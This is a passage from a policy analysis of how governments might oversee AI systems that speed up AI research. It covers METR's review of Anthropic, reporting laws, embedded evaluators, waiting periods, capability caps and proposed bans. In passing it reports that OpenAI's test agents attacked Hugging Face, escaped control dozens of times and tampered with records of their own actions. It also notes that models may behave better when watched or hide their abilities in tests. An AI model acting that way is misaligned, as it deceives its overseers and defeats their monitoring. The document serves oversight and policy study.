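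METR acknowledged that AECI measures tasks that a program or a language model can grade. It also warned that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define, according to NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). This matters because improving algorithms still requires somebody to choose which experiments are worth running. METR heard that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, with only some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

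METR saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would seriously hold back progress in the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this finding, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, including analysis of the bottlenecks. METR could reveal only that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It accepted that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in the statement that ETV Bharat reprinted, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

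Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published benchmarks. It might, but METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. A government that obtained the full report would know more but would probably still face a wide range of estimates.

### The companies' own figures

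In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that as of August, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads this work under human supervision, a level of automation the company calls AL4. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, so an error in how Claude judges research could distort the whole series.

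OpenAI announced in September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that by its own measurements it had reached an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

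These figures can't be compared, because Anthropic's is a share of the work done in one company, while OpenAI's milestone concerns the difficulty of tasks that a system can complete. A system could qualify as an intern while doing very little of a company's research. METR's estimate measures how fast models are improving, which neither of the others does. If Claude instantly did the work that would have taken up 26% of people's time, and had no effect on the rest, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. METR's estimate can be higher without contradicting Anthropic's figure, since Claude also assists with work that it doesn't lead.

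The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. He was projecting far ahead from only a few months of data. The early gains probably came from the work that was easiest to hand over, and the remaining work may include the decisions about research direction that are hardest for AI.

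### When a measurement should count as a warning

Anthropic had set itself an early-warning threshold for automated research, and its August 2026 Risk Report shows how hard such a threshold is to apply. The company still rated the risk "low", but with less confidence than before, because its models had become too capable for its best task-based tests, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The public version said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup could plausibly exceed 2.

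METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found that they had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". It concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports.

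This was METR's second dispute with the company over such a judgement. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same risk, partly because the staff survey behind that conclusion was small and its questions were too coarse.

By November, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic had crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules. McCandlish promised a report in the following weeks on how fast progress was inside the company and where it stood in relation to that policy.

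A threshold of 2 would be hard for governments to apply because it falls well inside METR's range of 1.3 to 3. Two honest assessors could look at the same data and disagree about whether a company had crossed it, and the company would benefit from the lower estimate. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) raises the related objection that Chan, Padarath and colleagues don't specify what values of the indicators would mean that automation had gone too far. A government could respond by deciding beforehand who makes the judgement and what happens when the evidence is unclear. For instance, it could require extra safeguards once an outside assessor finds it plausible that a company has crossed the threshold, and leave more burdensome measures until the evidence is stronger.

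## Reporting duties, audits and evaluators inside AI companies

Evidence that AI research is accelerating will lead a government to act only if a company has a duty to report it, someone competent reads the report, a threshold determines which findings require a decision, and an official has the power to respond. Each of these steps is currently weak. Suppose the compute a developer needs to reach a fixed score starts halving every two months. If the law requires the developer to report this, an expert confirms it, and the figure passes a limit the government set in advance, an official could demand stronger safeguards before the developer uses its next model for research.

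### Where the chain breaks

Many rules apply only when a company releases a model. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an order Trump signed in June 2026 asks for a month of access to advanced models before release. Such rules may never apply if a company keeps its best model for its own research. National Law Review recounts that OpenAI noticed its test agents' July attack on Hugging Face only after a target began tracking it, so neither a rule tied to release nor a duty to report known incidents would have caught it in time. Routine information is also missing, as Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting by frontier developers on how much of their research AI does, how much compute goes to experiments that AI directs, or how far AI's own ideas improve the models.

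Few people have the skills to interpret a report on automated research. Even METR, working inside a single company, remained unsure what might hold back progress there. A regulator would need people who could interpret reports from several companies at once, and would have to recruit them from the same small group that the companies hire from.

Thresholds are another problem, as METR's dispute with Anthropic over a twofold speed-up showed. A regulator cannot simply borrow them from the companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules on who decides.

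Governments tend to gain the power to act late. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, four months after the Hugging Face break-in. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major developer has identified. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state is also asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and that by the state's account OpenAI had reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, which would hardly affect a company of OpenAI's size. An order to change its practices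 could matter much more, but no court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

### What the laws cover

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers risks from AI models used inside the companies that develop them. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, and it is strictest for those with revenue above $500 million a year. These large developers must publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of this risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. In the worked example with r at 1.5, the last three of the ten doublings take about three months altogether, so software could become eight times as efficient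 between one summary and the next.

SB 53 doesn't require companies to report how far they have automated AI research. It defines catastrophic risk by outcomes, such as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident in which a model helps make a weapon or escapes its developer's control. A company whose research had become three times as fast would have to mention this only if it thought the change affected such a risk. The duty to report incidents, normally within 15 days of discovery, is also narrow. Loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Many near misses would fall outside both definitions. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers who report serious risks (CBS News, *California adopts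 new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*), so employees may reveal what a company leaves out.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is very similar. Both laws cover large-scale risks from internal use but have no mechanism for checking whether companies follow their own frameworks, as Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, points out in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in February 2026. New York gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an oversight office within its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers and may therefore be better prepared to question what a company says about itself.

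The European Union's AI Act is more demanding in some ways, but its scope is less certain. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development, and report serious incidents. The accompanying voluntary code of practice lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities developers should consider as a source of risk. However, the duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market. The Act exempts research, testing and development before that point, and its preamble makes a further exception for some models used purely for internal processes. Pistillo's *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2026) examines how far the Act still covers internal models under these provisions. The European Commission can fine a company or have a model withdrawn from the market, but withdrawal has little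 effect on a model that was never on the market.

California added two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register with the state from 2029, and SB 813 lets auditors apply for an official credential as an "independent verification organisation". Neither law requires developers to be audited, although an audit can reduce a developer's legal liability, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Nine days later, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. His order also raises the possibility of placing credentialed auditors on site at frontier developers.

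*Internal deployment gaps in AI regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) identifies three weaknesses in American and European rules. It is unclear whether the rules cover internal systems, companies assess systems at a single point in time although the systems keep changing, and regulators know much less than the companies do. Chan and colleagues add that existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover internal research or don't name the indicators that companies must report. They suggest requiring companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, which would improve estimates of r. They also suggest requiring companies to report how they decide to expand a model's internal use and which important research decisions involve AI.

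### Written reports, audits and embedded evaluators

A written report is the easiest form of scrutiny to arrange, but the company chooses what to emphasise. For example, METR thought Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration.

An auditor can check such a report against the company's records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) defines this work as rigorous verification by third parties with deep, secure access to information that isn't public. It proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit of one system over a limited period to continuous checks that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. An audit can also go beyond the company's own tests. Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes assessments in which outsiders choose their own methods to see whether a safety claim still holds.

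An evaluator embedded in a company can discover problems that an auditor would not know to ask about. One METR researcher and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, worked at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. OpenAI said it had since fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

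### Inspectors at nuclear plants and banks

Governments already place their own people inside dangerous or important businesses. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear power plants, and federal rules give them the same immediate access as regular employees. Plant staff may not announce that an inspector has arrived. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps examiners at the largest national banks it supervises. Chan and colleagues cite both agencies as models for AI, and Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision.

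The comparison between AI evaluators and nuclear or bank inspectors is weakest on enforcement power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a reactor to shut down, and a bank supervisor can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice. METR can publish what it finds, within agreed limits, but it cannot make Anthropic do anything. Nuclear inspectors can also check a plant against its licence and detailed technical rules, while AI evaluators often have to work out what a safe practice would be. An AI model may also behave better when it is being watched, a problem that reactor inspectors don't face.

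Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that METR's six people will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, whereas large banks have whole teams of rotating examiners. Krell may have an interest in more auditing because his firm works in security, but six people cannot follow the work of thousands of employees and a much larger number of AI agents. They may not need to if they can choose freely what to sample.

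Regulators with permanent access and legal powers can still fail to get problems fixed in time. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified problems but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. An AI regulator that waited for certainty could make the same mistake and have much less time to recover.

### What evaluators can see now

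The companies' current arrangements are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as one page long. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all this. The accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

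The accord covers training, so it applies before a model's release. But its four commitments don't mention automated AI research or require a company to send the auditor's findings to the government. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also sets no common testing method and names no official auditor. Two companies could therefore both comply while giving their auditors very different access.

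Anthropic gives METR more access and more freedom to publish than it gives other evaluators. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks. The company has given up the right to block METR's publications and can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. By contrast, SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

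OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". The programme that OpenAI announced on 16 November gives more limited access to four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the task, they can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI answers that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.

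Apollo's terms are an example of these limits. Six of its staff will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their developers' intentions and whether anyone would notice. They can speak only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, though they can suggest others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If an employee tells them something important, they can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data merely because it makes the company look bad, but if it cited commercial secrecy, outsiders would struggle to tell whether that was the real reason.

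Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, which matter most for automated research. The announced assessments also don't measure how much AI is speeding up OpenAI's work. METR has estimated this for Anthropic, so a government that wanted to know whether the whole industry was accelerating would have detailed outside evidence about only one company.

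### Standards now or audits first

Ball accepts that automated research could lead to anything from a one-time jump in the pace of progress to superintelligence within months, but he opposes technical standards for now. He doubts officials could design rules that improve on what developers already do, and thinks a bad rule could easily make safety worse. For example, a law requiring a particular test could keep engineers busy with it long after models had learned to recognise it. He also expects more advanced AI to change which standards are technically possible and which ones people want.

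He proposes that private auditors, under public oversight, check whether AI companies follow their own safety plans, as auditors do for financial accounts. If Walmart had to publish its income but nobody audited the figures, investors would have little reason to believe them. In the United States, private firms audit companies' accounts, a private nonprofit writes the accounting standards, and a federal agency oversees the system. AI has no such arrangement, so when people questioned whether OpenAI had followed its safety policy when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, they could only argue about it online.

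The comparison with accounting also weakens Ball's argument, because financial auditors check a company's books against shared principles that the company did not write. If auditors instead check an AI company against its own plan, the company can pass by promising very little. Waiting is also risky, because if progress becomes much faster, the better standards Ball hopes for may arrive after the period when governments most need them.

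Governments have options between setting detailed standards and setting none. An article in National Law Review suggests that regulators name the conduct they want to prevent, such as a system escaping its permitted environment or misleading its supervisors, and let each company show how it prevents this. The article would also have companies name a senior person answerable for each highly autonomous system, as broker-dealers must name supervisors for their automated trading. Neither idea requires officials to know the best way to train a model. Nor does a duty to report fixed indicators, which Ball's argument against technical standards doesn't rule out.

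### Capture, secrecy and cost

Evaluators who depend on a company may become reluctant to criticise it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and is paying for the work, although the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators responded to such arrangements with an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined.

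AB 1405 offers a partial remedy by barring auditors from work where a business or financial interest could reasonably be expected to affect their judgement, and from checking their own earlier work. People who were responsible at the company for what is being audited must wait 12 months before they can take part in the audit. A government could also separate payment from the choice of auditor. National banks must by law pay fees to the Comptroller of the Currency, but they can't dismiss an examiner by withholding payment. Evaluators can also seek donations. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which makes it less dependent on developers' money, though it still needs their permission to enter their companies.

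This permission gives a company influence even over an evaluator it doesn't pay, because the evaluator could lose its access after a critical report. Amodei wants AI legislation to require embedded evaluators, along with other measures such as testing and limits on speed. A legal right of entry would remove the most obvious way to punish a critic, and it would also apply to companies that never volunteered.

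Companies have good reasons to worry that giving evaluators access will expose their secrets. An evaluator who sees a more efficient training method could take it to a rival, which would speed up the race that the evaluation was meant to make safer. Evaluators are also targets for thieves. METR has disclosed two security incidents this year, one involving a stolen access key for public models, though it believes no sensitive information was lost. OpenAI dealt with part of the problem in the summer by making visitors use company devices that stayed on the premises.

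Secrecy can also hide failures. After the summer pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators couldn't independently reveal what OpenAI had removed. Staff may also be cautious about talking. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. A law could let companies redact the public version of a report but give the regulator the full one. Someone outside the company would then see the evidence, and trade secrets would be protected from competitors, provided the regulator could keep them safe.

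Audit fees seem to be the smaller part of the burden on companies. Ball estimates that public companies spend under 0.10% of revenue on them on average, a figure he got by asking OpenAI's Codex to analyse official filings. At that rate, a developer with revenue of $50 billion would pay less than $50 million a year. AI audits may cost more than financial audits, which follow a settled routine, especially if engineers have to stop work to help. Chan and colleagues would limit the strictest requirements to companies at the frontier of automated research or above a capability threshold, which would spare small developers and concentrate the few qualified evaluators where they are most useful.

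## Speed limits, pauses and bans on AI that builds AI

If an evaluator tells an official that a company's research is accelerating, the official needs the power to slow it down. Congress has passed no law for this purpose, but several proposals would create one. The mildest would require a wait of two to three months before a new model may be used to help build its successor. The strictest would imprison people who build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in most fields.

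The most detailed proposal from inside the industry is Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026. He rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants a law that slows frontier developers and exempts smaller companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes his five principles. Companies would assess a model's alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began to train it or use it internally, and would report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in biology, cyber security, loss of control and national security, and regulators could block a release, training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Every frontier developer would have to host embedded evaluators. A waiting period would limit how fast AI could improve AI. Finally, companies could not pass certain capability levels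 until their safety had improved to match. States could add stricter rules, and companies would remain liable for harm.

### A waiting period

Amodei's waiting period would start once a company had trained a model much more capable than earlier ones. For 60 to 90 days, the company could use that model for safety work but not to advance later frontier models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic's own 14-day rule works the same way. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the idea to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. The wait gives people time to study a model before using it to work on the next one.

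Suppose a company takes 180 days to develop a model, and each new model makes research twice as fast. The second generation takes 90 days, the third 45, and so on. Ten generations take about 360 days, and the last takes about eight hours. If all work on capabilities stopped for 75 days after each of the first nine models, all ten generations would take about 1,035 days.

That figure is an upper bound, because the rule restricts only the newest model and staff can keep working with older ones. During the first model's waiting period, the company can do about 42% of the work on the second model with the AI it already had. The company then uses the first model to finish the rest in about 53 days, so the second generation takes 128 days instead of 165. If the company always uses the best model whose waiting period has ended, ten generations take about 548 days.

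| Waiting period | Ten generations if capability work stops during each wait | Ten generations if work continues with older models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 360 days | 360 days |
| 14 days | 486 days | 407 days |
| 60 days | 900 days | 516 days |
| 75 days | 1,035 days | 548 days |
| 90 days | 1,170 days | 574 days |

A 75-day wait therefore gains about six months in this example, compared with the upper bound of 22. Amodei argued in his September essay that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent them on alignment, according to Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale*. His proposed wait might not gain that much time.

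The rule also wouldn't stop the acceleration. By the end of the 75-day case, the company finishes a new model every 11 days, while still using its fourth model to do the research. The rule sets a minimum time between a model's completion and its use, but not between one model and the next. A legislator could close this gap by also requiring an interval between frontier models. But the example may understate the delay, because it assumes that older models can do the same research as new ones, only more slowly. If each new model could do work that its predecessors couldn't, the delay would be closer to the upper bound. Long training runs would also slow the later generations, with or without a rule.

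A company could get around a waiting period by letting a half-trained model do research before training officially ended, or by releasing many small improvements, none of them "much more capable" than the last, so that the wait never began. It could also exploit the exemption for safety work. Ball, who now works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, points out in Hyperdimensional that research on alignment and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) can improve capabilities too. Removing the exemption would be worse, since the wait is supposed to give people time for that research. An enforcing agency would need the company's internal usage logs, and probably embedded evaluators who could ask what each project was for.

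Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, considers the proposed waits too short. He told TechCrunch, in remarks that Common Dreams reprints, that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The figures above support him on the waiting period. But Amodei also wants regulators to be able to block training runs, and a regulator willing to use that power could stop the acceleration.

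### Limits on capability

A cap on capability growth would forbid companies from training or deploying a model that scored more than a set amount above the best model of the previous month or year. Unlike a waiting period, it would prevent a company from making up for a delay with a larger increase in capability.

OpenAI has proposed limiting how capable AI becomes, rather than how fast it improves. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The company argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if they couldn't understand it. The limit would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved.

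Either kind of limit requires a measure of capability. OpenAI favours using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. If a model typically gives the word that actually comes next a one-in-ten chance, its perplexity is 10, and a better model has a lower figure. Perplexity takes little computing power to calculate and is hard to improve by training for a particular test. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that the figures are difficult to compare between companies and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A company could stay within a perplexity limit while using reinforcement learning to make its models much better at research. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come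 from the company's internal code.

A broader index would measure more of these gains, but it would bring back the problem METR had at Anthropic, where the estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team scaled the tests. A company might comply with an annual cap on one scale and break it on another. A model might also hide its abilities during a test, or a company might build several specialised systems that each stayed under the limit. A capability cap also wouldn't limit how many copies of a model a company runs. If software became ten times as efficient with no gain in capability, the company could run ten times as many AI researchers without breaking the rule.

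OpenAI does not say who would enforce its limits. It wants developers to adopt common standards and, as Diario TI notes, gives government no specific role. Companies that agreed among themselves to hold back products might break antitrust law, so Amodei suggested in September that the government grant them waivers.

### Safety conditions for further training

Amodei prefers a safety condition to a limit on computing power. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds, and a company could train or deploy a model beyond a threshold only if safety had improved to match. He suggests CAISSI, a government body that already works with Anthropic on testing, as the agency, but does not say where the thresholds should be. OpenAI's second principle is similar. Its first threshold would depend on "monitorability", roughly whether people can follow what a model is doing, because OpenAI's models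 have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

Unlike a fixed delay, a safety condition gives a company a reason to spend money on safety, because the sooner it meets the condition, the sooner it can move on. But capability and safety have no common unit, so somebody has to judge whether an improvement in one matches an improvement in the other.

Much then depends on who bears the burden of proof. A model whose risks are uncertain is more likely to go ahead if the regulator must prove it dangerous than if the company must prove it safe. In his essay, Amodei proposes letting regulators block unacceptable risks, but he doesn't specify how much evidence they would need. According to Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted a draft bill in October that would have let the government block a model only if it threatened imminent catastrophic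 harm. In a post reprinted by Common Dreams, Bullock told readers to judge Anthropic by its actions. The company's response to a strong bill would be better evidence of its position than either the draft or the essay.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, object to the whole approach. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become, so case-by-case approval would let companies continue with official endorsement. This is a serious objection if the rule allows training unless a regulator finds a fault. It is weaker if the rule forbids training until the company makes a convincing case, because not knowing the danger would then be a reason to refuse. In practice, a rule of this second kind could amount to an indefinite pause.

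Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would put the burden on companies. On 29 September, Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, described a summary that Khanna, a California Democrat, gave CNBC before introducing the bill. A new federal agency would license both the training and the deployment of frontier models. Auditors inside every frontier laboratory would report directly to the agency, and companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model. Employees who disabled safeguards, logging or kill switches would face criminal penalties. These penalties would apply to the people best placed to evade a licence, but they could also make staff reluctant to admit honest mistakes.

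### A temporary pause

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would start with a pause. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it on 23 September as S. 5493, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. The Standard reports that the House bill generally covers systems trained with at least 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules.

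The bill would replace the pause with a permanent approval process. Companies would have to submit plans to the department before developing a system and get its approval before deploying one publicly, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Because the pause depends on the department's staffing, a president who left posts empty out of dislike for the department would prolong the pause, and one who disliked the pause could fill the posts quickly and issue weak rules. The ban on modifying covered systems could also do harm if it had no exceptions, because a company sometimes has to retrain a released model to fix a safety fault.

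During the pause, developers could prepare for its end by buying chips and testing new algorithms on models below the threshold. If software efficiency kept tripling each year, after two years a model trained with just under 10^25 calculations would match one that had previously needed nine times as many. The secretary of the new department could lower the threshold once a year to account for this. That might be enough at today's pace, but in the worked example with r at 1.5, the last seven of the ten doublings take about a year and cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 128.

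Campaigners have also asked the courts for a halt. On 12 November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco under Section 17200, California's law against unfair business practices. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that they want an injunction barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best. The plaintiffs base their case partly on the executives' own warnings. They also argue that the danger could grow as companies hand AI research to AI, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*.

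A freeze of this kind would bind only the five companies and would preserve their ranking, since the company with the best model would keep its lead. A judge would also have to decide, without a specialist agency, whether one model was more capable than another. One of the plaintiffs, the Alliance for Secure AI, had taken a different view seven weeks earlier, when Sanders and Casar published their bill. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, credited them for acting but called for a more measured approach.

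States have asked for narrower orders against OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Florida asked a judge in September to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight, and that the motion was still pending in mid-November. Eight other states sued in October over harm to ChatGPT users. They want a court to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. Nobody currently knows how to guarantee that, so the order could amount to a ban if a court granted it as worded.

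### A one-month pause at the threshold

A pause could also be short and planned in advance. A work-in-progress note from Forethought proposes that the United States commit now to halting frontier development for one month when an intelligence explosion begins. A panel of experts would decide when that point had come, guided by technical benchmarks, investment figures and economic indicators. During the month, the government would hold a convention on how to govern what followed, including limits on further AI development and the protection of democracy. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too.

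The note argues that time is most valuable at this point, because the signs would be clearer than they are now and AI could help people deliberate. A fixed date would also turn a gradual change into an event that politicians could respond to. If the leading country were more than a month ahead, it would keep its lead.

But a month would be too long to wait if the explosion took days and unnecessary if it took decades. The note's author expects it to last months or a few years, and replies that governments could schedule the pause to begin automatically. Laggards might use the month to steal a leader's models. A commenter on the note adds that the panel might wrongly declare an explosion because AI had passed some benchmark. METR and Anthropic's disagreement over a twofold speed-up suggests that the panel's job would be hard. Governments might also lack the will to pause. If progress were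 ten times as fast as today, a month's pause would forgo ten months of progress at the present rate, so the pressure to break the commitment would be strongest just when it fell due. Drafting the treaties beforehand would help, since delegates could hardly write them from scratch in a month.

### A permanent ban

The Sanders-Casar bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can act in ways that could destroy or disempower humanity. It adds "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people, or modify the system's own functions. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could be banned from the industry for ten years. The government could break up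 companies that violated the law, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

The bill's list of precursors would matter first, because a company can't easily tell in advance whether a training run will produce superintelligence, and a prosecutor who waited until it had would be too late. But the list may cover systems that already exist. In July, OpenAI's test agents tried to tamper with records of their own actions, which looks a lot like deceiving people. Regulators who read the list strictly might have to take current products off the market, but under a looser reading a company could argue that its model only deceived people in artificial tests.

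The phrase "most fields" is also hard to apply. Computers have outperformed people at some tasks for decades, as TechRadar notes, and regulators would have to decide how many fields were too many. A company could stay legal by deliberately leaving its system weak in enough fields, but the system could still drive an intelligence explosion if it remained strong in AI research.

A permanent ban also differs from every other rule here because progress in safety research would not loosen it. OpenAI would raise its ceiling as safety techniques improved, while Sanders and Casar would keep the ban even if somebody solved alignment. Keeping it makes sense if the objection is that people would lose power to superintelligence however well it behaved. For someone who mainly fears misaligned systems, a ban that ended once developers met a demanding safety standard would give the same protection with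 fewer drawbacks.

### Weak and strong recursion

Khanna's bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves or change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves. The ban could stop the whole industry or no one, depending on what counts as self-improvement.

Ball distinguishes weak recursion from strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input into making more and better versions of itself. Iron Age smiths used iron to make iron, and railways carried the materials for more railways. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own, which Ball thinks has never happened. He supports laws that keep people in control "not just in name but in actual fact", but opposes a ban on weak recursion, which has been normal in AI research for years.

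Ball sees METR's study of Anthropic as evidence of weak recursion. METR found faster progress on well-specified tasks, and he suspects that people did most of the specifying. That fits METR's finding that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people. By his definitions, then, companies are not known to do anything today that a ban on strong recursion would forbid, but a ban on weak recursion would forbid the way they all work.

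The distinction is useful for drafting a law, but less useful for judging the danger. An intelligence explosion doesn't need strong recursion. If people set the goals and AI did nearly everything else, years of progress could still happen in months. Ball himself says that weak recursion could make capabilities grow faster over the next year or so than ever before. In his historical examples, people also did all the design. Railways carried the rails for new lines, for instance, but people still designed those lines. Such precedents become less reassuring as AI takes over more of the design.

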